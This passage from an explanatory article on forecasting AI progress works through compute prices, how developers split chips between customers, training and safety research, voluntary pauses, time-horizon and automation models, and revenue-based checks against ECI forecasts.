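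The exact increases are uncertain because measures of rental prices differ. In mid-October, renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, while the advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). All these figures leave out most of what the largest developers pay under long contracts. But rental prices have clearly risen, and so have some purchase prices. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that the price of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation chip, rose from about $8,565 in March 2025 to $16,000. Even in the shortage scenario, Matsuoka assumed that hardware costs would keep falling.

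The investment formula suggests that unusually strong demand caused most of this scarcity. If the price of compute rises 35% a year while supply grows 3.4-fold, g_p is 0.30 and g_T is 1.22. These rates require a g_V of about 0.59, which means the market grows 1.8-fold a year instead of 1.1-fold. Supply is only a little below the baseline, and the forecast is still about 15 ECI points a year. This calculation is rough because it treats rents as the price of all compute and assumes training gets a constant share of chips.

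*Какая амортизация GPU?* offers the Jevons effect as one explanation for the higher rents, because more efficient models make old chips more useful. In the formula, better algorithms push the price up when supply is limited. But if algorithms improved sixfold a year and supply still grew 4.1-fold, the price would fall by about 2% a year. At these values, better algorithms could explain why compute stopped getting cheaper, but not why H100 rents rose by a third.

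### Customers and research sharing the same chips

So far, the share of compute that goes to training has been constant in both models. Developers can use many of the same chips to serve customers, train models or run experiments, and they can change the split much faster than they can buy more chips.

The split of compute between serving customers and developing models varies widely. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 27% of its compute bill ($2.38 billion of $8.95 billion) on serving paying customers, down from 44% a year earlier. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. An older article, Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, gives a guess that developers used 60% of their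 compute for customers, 30% for training and 10% for experiments. It describes these numbers as extremely rough, and its customer share is far above Anthropic's.

Anthropic's figures can illustrate how strong demand might slow training at first and speed it up later. Suppose demand for its models doubled overnight and the company served all of it with the chips it already had. Serving customers would then take 54% of its compute, leaving 46% for everything else, down from 73%. If training were cut in proportion, the next model would get 37% less compute and score about 3 ECI points lower.

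The extra customers would also bring in another $16.3 billion every six months. About 66% of that, or $10.8 billion, would remain after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. This is more than Anthropic's whole compute bill for the half-year, so the company could afford to double its chips. The new chips would arrive 12 to 18 months later and give training twice as much compute as before the surge, worth about 4.5 ECI points. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the new customers pay as much as the old ones and that the additional chips cost no more than the existing ones.

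The investment formula includes only the second stage because it converts higher revenue into more compute immediately. It could therefore predict faster progress during the first year of such a surge, when progress was slowing.

Anthropic seems to have avoided much of the initial slowdown by limiting customers' usage. It told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its available compute, and Epoch AI notes that the company reduced quotas at peak hours. The share of compute going to customers fell while sales rose sharply. According to Tom's Hardware, revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that revenue in that quarter was almost 15 times its level a year earlier, while compute and infrastructure costs were only four times as high. The difference between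 revenue and these costs helps pay for later training.

Gan models how much moving compute away from research delays AI progress. The model covers the period from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts, and this period lasts 18 months at full speed. The rate of progress depends on the square root of research compute, and total compute doubles every six months. If a developer halves research's share of compute, progress at any moment is 71% as fast as it would be with the same AI and total compute but the original share. The developer then finishes 4.1 months late. Without growth in total compute, the delay would be 7.5 months.

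Safety research competes with customers and capability research for chips. In Gan's model, a developer can raise the share of compute for safety from 5% to almost 15% without delaying any new capability if the extra compute comes from serving customers. If nearly all of a similar increase comes from capability research instead, the delay is about 1.2 months. But total compute in this model grows at a fixed rate whatever customers pay. In a demand-side model, the first choice would also reduce later compute, because serving fewer customers leaves less money for new chips.

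### Pauses by choice

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work on new models in August and September 2026 because of safety concerns. The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns even as demand for its products was growing.

Neither model would have predicted this. The production-side model assumes that compute grows, and in the demand-side model, strong demand only gives developers a reason to train more.

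The effect of adding a pause to the model depends on what the developer stops doing. If a two-month pause in the baseline stops only training, while chips keep arriving and researchers keep improving algorithms, the next model comes out late but there is no lasting loss. If work on algorithms stops too, the developer permanently loses two months of algorithmic progress, or about 1.2 ECI points. If it also stops adding compute and never catches up, the loss is about 2.7 points.

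The timing of a pause also matters. Gan's equations imply that stopping all capability research for the first two months of the 18-month period would delay the end by only about three weeks, while stopping for the last two months would delay it by almost eight weeks. The early pause causes a shorter delay because the developer has fewer chips at that point and can make up the lost work quickly once it has more.

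The same growth in compute makes a long pause harder to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that agree to stop advancing their AI systems when one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it waited two years, it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have far more compute by then. Gan offers these figures as an illustration, not as estimates of any country's real position.

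A pause could also raise or lower revenue. A developer with more customers than it can serve could use the chips freed from training to serve them, then spend the extra income on compute. But if its rivals keep training, it may lose those customers to a better model. According to thezvi's reading of the stock-market filing, Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. To predict pauses, a demand-side model would need to include how rivals respond and what developers expect an accident to cost them.

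## Making a forecast and checking it

"How many points will the best ECI score gain between September 2026 and September 2029?" is a better forecasting question than "How capable will AI be in three years?" because anyone can check the answer. It still needs details, such as whether unreleased models count. A forecast of time horizons also needs a success rate, because models reach any given horizon later at 80% than at 50%.

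After setting the measure and the date, the forecaster extends the recent trend and runs a production-side model. The forecaster then checks whether users and investors could pay for the compute the model assumes. The last step is to state a range and write down what evidence would show the forecast to be wrong.

### Extending the trend

If Epoch AI's trend of 14 ECI points a year since September 2024 continues, the gain over three years will be 42 points. This baseline needs no theory of what drives progress, but a forecaster who departs from it should be able to name the driver that will change.

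The choice of starting date matters a lot. Before the break of April 2024, the best score rose by about 8 points a year, which would give only 24 points over three years. Time horizons are even more sensitive to the starting date. METR originally estimated that they had doubled every seven months since 2019, but since 2023 they have doubled every 131 days. Over three years, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 35 and the faster one by about 330.

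### If compute growth slows

Compute is one driver that could change. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that bigger projects take longer to build. The largest AI supercomputer Epoch AI knew of needed around 300 megawatts of power. A tenfold expansion could require over a million chips and more than a gigawatt, and data centres of that size usually take several years to build. Meta's Hyperion site has a lead time of four to five years, although the developer Crusoe aimed to expand its Abilene campus to 1.2 gigawatts within two.

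Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated what a slowdown would do to time horizons. Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × T)

Ȧ ∝ E^λ × A^(1−β)

F is a rule that converts effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation is the idea production function with experimental compute, E, in place of researchers. On a steady path, algorithmic efficiency grows at λ / β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of compute, both grow at the same rate, g, and

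growth rate of time horizon = slope × (1 + λ / β) × g

The slope is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.45, so ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8. Because time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they infer that the slope is constant too. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

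This effect is much stronger than in the basic production-side formula, where algorithms keep improving at a fixed rate. There, halving the growth rate of training compute lowers the forecast by only 29%, from 17 ECI points a year to 12.

The difference comes from the assumption that research depends on experimental compute alone. Extra researchers, human or AI, add nothing in the model, so it rules out self-sustaining acceleration from better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues call the assumption contestable and adopt it partly because it simplifies the mathematics. In an appendix they add human staff, growing 1.6-fold a year, and halving compute growth then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But they don't test the possibility most likely to overturn the result, which is that AI systems multiply research labour.

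They checked the constant slope on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in size. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, though the line flattened somewhat at the top. Part of the flattening seems to come from how the developers balanced model size against training data, because adjusting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%.

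The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which a news outlet reported in September 2025. Under these projections, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. In the forecast, this slowdown delays a 50% time horizon of one month from 2029 to 2033, and an 80% horizon of one month by seven years.

A slowdown delays distant milestones more because more of the path to them falls in the slow period. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 arrives a year late, while one due in 2033 arrives five years late. Delays would also be longer if extra compute brings diminishing gains, with a one-week horizon arriving seven years late instead of two.

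The exact dates are already doubtful because they are based on the seven-month doubling time. Time horizons have grown faster since 2023, and at that pace models would pass more milestones before the slowdown began. The relation between compute and time horizons is more useful than the dates because a forecaster can apply it to any projection of compute.

### If AI does most of the research

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, gives AI labour a much larger role. It simplifies a model with 33 parameters to one with eight. Algorithmic efficiency grows according to

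Ȧ = (L / (1 − f))^α × compute^ζ × A^(1−β)

Here f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI does half of the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much labour, and if it does 99%, each gets a hundred times as much. The exponents α and ζ limit how much this labour and the available compute contribute.

The share f rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it. Kwa chose this curve to be conservative, and for the same reason assumed that progress on automated tasks can't make up for slow progress on the others.

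He describes his inputs as educated guesses. In January 2026, AI could do between a quarter and half of the tasks, and algorithmic efficiency was growing fivefold a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. Staff numbers double every year until 2029 and then grow by 10% a year. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. (The note puts this in the middle of the year in one place and late in the year in another.)

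The date depends most on β, which describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and on how much extra effective compute is needed to automate more tasks. Kwa's range implies that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. On the same curve, going from 50% to 99% takes between about 1,000 and 240 million times as much. At the initial pace of 13-fold growth a year, reaching 99% from 50% would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years. In the full model the pace changes, because automation speeds up research while compute growth slows.

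Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. That seems too strong, because Whitfill and colleagues have a projection with no sudden wall in which AI systems still fail half of all month-long software tasks in 2033, and such systems could hardly do 99% of AI research.

The two forecasts differ mainly in how much extra labour helps when compute for experiments is scarce. In Kwa's formula, labour and compute have an elasticity of substitution of 1, so more labour always helps, though with diminishing returns. Whitfill and colleagues give labour no weight. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this elasticity and got one estimate well above 1 and another near zero, so we can't use the existing data to choose between the forecasts.

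### Checking whether anyone can pay

Both models take the growth of compute as given. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that compute can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the cost. A forecaster can check this roughly by converting the projected compute into a yearly cost.

In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $68 billion a year and its spending on compute at about $20 billion. Suppose its compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the historical rate for training compute. If the price of compute falls 26% a year, its compute bill rises 4.5 × 0.74, or 3.3-fold, each year. If the price stays constant, the bill rises 4.5-fold.

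| Year | Compute bill, price falling 26% a year | Compute bill, constant price | Revenue if it triples each year | Revenue if it doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $20 billion | $20 billion | $68 billion | $68 billion |
| 2027 | $67 billion | $90 billion | $204 billion | $136 billion |
| 2028 | $222 billion | $405 billion | $612 billion | $272 billion |
| 2029 | $739 billion | $1.8 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $544 billion |
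| 2030 | $2.5 trillion | $8.2 trillion | $5.5 trillion | $1.1 trillion |

If compute prices fall and revenue triples each year, compute costs 29% of revenue in 2026 and 45% in 2030, which a developer might be able to afford. If prices fall but revenue only doubles each year, the compute bill exceeds revenue in 2029. If prices stay constant, even revenue that triples each year barely covers the bill in 2029. Investors could cover the shortfall for a year or two at most, because it grows so quickly.

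The forecast is harder to reconcile with GDP. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* puts the US economy at $30 trillion and estimates that unusually high spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment made GDP 0.2% to 0.3% larger in the second quarter of 2025. In the table's cheapest case, Anthropic's compute alone would cost 2.5% of US GDP in 2029 and 8% in 2030. Four developers of that size would spend about a third of US GDP on compute in 2030. US GDP isn't a strict limit, because their customers and investors are worldwide, but a larger economy would delay the problem by only a year or so.

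The economist Basil Halperin develops the long-run version of this argument in *Running out of GDP*, which Cunningham and colleagues listed as forthcoming in September 2026. They summarise the concern as productivity growing too slowly to support continued investment in AI research. Once spending stops rising as a share of the economy, it grows only as fast as the economy, at perhaps 3% a year. With compute getting 26% cheaper each year, developers could then buy only 1.4 times as much each year as the year before. The basic formula then gives about 9 ECI points a year if algorithms keep improving as before, and about 4 if algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth.

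*Slowdown After 2028* similarly argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. After such a slowdown, repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until about 2050. But AI that greatly raised output would also raise the GDP limit, as happens in *GATE*. A forecaster who uses that limit therefore has to assume that AI won't speed up economic growth very much before funding runs short.

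Money might run short even sooner if investors lost patience. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a frontier training run costs about $500 million in compute, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If these investments don't produce revenue, companies may cut spending sharply, and progress would then depend more on algorithms.

We can correct the three-year ECI forecast by assuming that revenue doubles every year and developers spend a constant share of it on compute. With compute prices falling 26% a year, developers can buy 2 / 0.74 = 2.7 times as much compute each year as the year before, instead of 4.5 times as much. This is close to the 2.6-fold growth that Kwa assumed. The formula then gives about 14 points a year, or about 11 if algorithmic progress slows in proportion.

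### Revenue as a measure of progress

Revenue can also serve as a measure of capability. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts, originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an "automated coder" would need. It defines this as an AI so useful that the leading developer would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added revenue and uplift (how much more productive AI makes people) as evidence. The group's timelines became slightly shorter, and it said it was somewhat more confident in them.

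As an invented example of a revenue anchor, suppose a forecaster believes that a developer with an automated coder would earn $500 billion a year. If a developer's revenue is now $68 billion a year and triples annually, it reaches the anchor in 1.8 years. If revenue doubles annually, it takes 2.9 years. If the anchor is $2 trillion and revenue triples annually, it takes 3.1 years.

This method uses revenue only as an indicator of how useful the systems have become. It is not a demand-side model, because revenue doesn't fund anything in the calculation. Revenue has an advantage over benchmarks, since customers pay for work they want done. But nobody knows how much revenue corresponds to an automated coder, and a wrong guess directly shifts the forecast date.

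Readers raised two further objections on the AI Futures Project's website. If several developers have similar models, competition could hold revenue down however capable the models become. Revenue could also rise without any gain in capability, because suppliers finance some of their customers' purchases and many companies are still paying for trials. These effects would bias estimates of capability based on revenue in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

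Uplift is also hard to measure, because the increase in code output, even when counted precisely, can be much larger than the estimated gain in productivity. Anthropic has reported that each of its contributors merges eight times as much code a day as before AI. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies an uplift above twofold for individual researchers.

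### Stating a range

The methods give these forecasts for the gain in the best ECI score over three years:

| Method | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Trend since September 2024 | 42 |
| Basic formula, compute growing 4.5-fold a year | 51 |
| Basic formula, compute growing 2.7-fold a year | 41 |
| The same, with algorithms slowing in proportion to compute | 34 |
| The same, with the corrected slope of 5 and a matching rate of algorithmic progress | 28 |
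| Basic formula, compute growing 2.7-fold a year and algorithms improving sixfold | 54 |

The middle of the table is around 40 points, but the spread from 28 to 54 isn't a probability interval. It leaves out long pauses and any new training method as important as the one behind reasoning models. A forecaster who wants to be right four times out of five should probably use a wider range, perhaps 25 to 60 points, though those limits are a matter of judgement.

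The forecaster should also record the assumptions behind the range, because a forecast can be right by luck. If the best score rises by 40 points as forecast but compute grows only 1.5-fold a year, the model was wrong even though the forecast was correct. For the forecast above, the useful things to track are the growth of training compute, its price, developers' revenue and the share of that revenue they spend on compute. The forecaster can then decide in advance which results would be a reason to redo the calculation, such as a first-year gain of less than 7 points or more than 22.

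Some published forecasts would be hard to check in this way. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 METR study in which experts and forecasters estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among forecasters with strong records. The question is precise, but outsiders may never learn the answer, since developers have published little about training compute since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Jack Clark of Anthropic, who gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system "could autonomously build its own successor". Unless a developer lets a system try, people could disagree for years about whether it could.

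### How earlier forecasts have done

The break in 2024 gives a rough test. Over the two years from September 2024, the old trend of 8 points a year would have given a gain of 16 points, and the basic production-side formula would have given 34. The actual gain, based on Epoch AI's estimated trend, was about 28, so the formula came closer. For the years before the break, though, the formula gives about double the actual pace, so there is little evidence that it forecasts well. The test also favors the formula, because the data used to estimate its slope include models released after 2024.

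Simple extrapolation of time horizons underestimated their growth. METR published its first estimate in March 2025. Over the 14 months from then to May 2026, a seven-month doubling time implied a fourfold rise, while the 131-day doubling time implies more than a ninefold rise.

Experts have also tended to underestimate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its panel was doing so substantially. This doesn't mean that the most aggressive forecasts were right, and it doesn't test experts' beliefs about economic effects.

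The best-known aggressive forecast is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, says in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that the scenario's pace was close to the lead author's median forecast when the group began writing. He also says the group gave up some plausibility to include more detail. It would therefore be unfair to count every missed detail as a failed prediction.

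Later forecasts show more about how the scenario's team judged the pace. Around the start of 2026, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, put his median for an automated coder in late 2029, well after the scenario's date. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that three months later he had moved it to mid-2028. In November, the AI Futures Project titled another update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The dates aren't directly comparable, because an automated coder and an intelligence explosion are different milestones. Still, forecasts that move by more than a year within a few months should carry a wide range. Forecasters are right to revise, but revisions make a forecast harder to score, because supporters and critics can each point to a different version.

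Kwa's model doesn't have a record of this kind. He would like to test it on data from before 2026, but thinks this probably isn't feasible because AI did so little AI research before 2025. The effect that matters most in his model is therefore almost absent from that data.

### Why the tests are weak

METR's time horizons are becoming less useful to forecasters. To measure a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time, but the best models now succeed at most of its tasks. In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at at least 16 hours, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If progress sped up or slowed down after that, METR's measurements might not show it.

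The older measurements have problems too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement of how long people take, so it used an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

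GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes, so the 131-day doubling time covers the easy doublings. A forecaster who chooses to extend this trend assumes that harder doublings will happen just as quickly. Nguyen and Fithian dispute that each doubling represents the same amount of progress, not that horizons have grown exponentially.

Even perfect measurements wouldn't show how long the growth will last, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential. Suppose one quantity doubles every year, another follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 100, and both start at 1. After three years they reach 8 and 7.5, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. After eight years they reach 256 and 72.

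Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted such a curve to METR's data on 15 leading models up to November 2025. In their fit, growth starts to slow on 6 June 2025. The average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. As Ge and colleagues acknowledge, this comparison favours their curve, because they fitted it by minimising errors in the horizons themselves and scored both curves the same way, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. They also scored the curves on the data used to fit them, and they don't present the result as a forecast.

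Later data don't fit this curve. An S-shaped curve of this kind levels off at twice its midpoint height. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of less than four hours, so the ceiling would be below eight hours, and Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is well above that. But a curve with a later midpoint could fit the new data as well. Ge and colleagues also tried a model in which basic ability and reasoning improve along separate S-shaped curves and multiply each other. Its midpoint for reasoning is June 2026, after METR's tasks had nearly reached their limit. On this view, exponential growth continues only if developers keep finding new abilities that multiply the existing ones, as they did with reasoning.

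Benchmarks can also mislead a forecaster about demand. METR found that the people who maintain software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

Past growth can't show which kind of model is right either. Compute, algorithms, revenue and investment all rose together, so a modeller can fit the same 14 to 17 ECI points a year by assuming a path for compute or by deriving one from revenue. We need a period when these quantities stop rising together, for example because revenue stalls while developers can still raise money. Long contracts would delay the answer by a year or more, which is another reason to record the price of compute and the size of new orders along with the capability scores.
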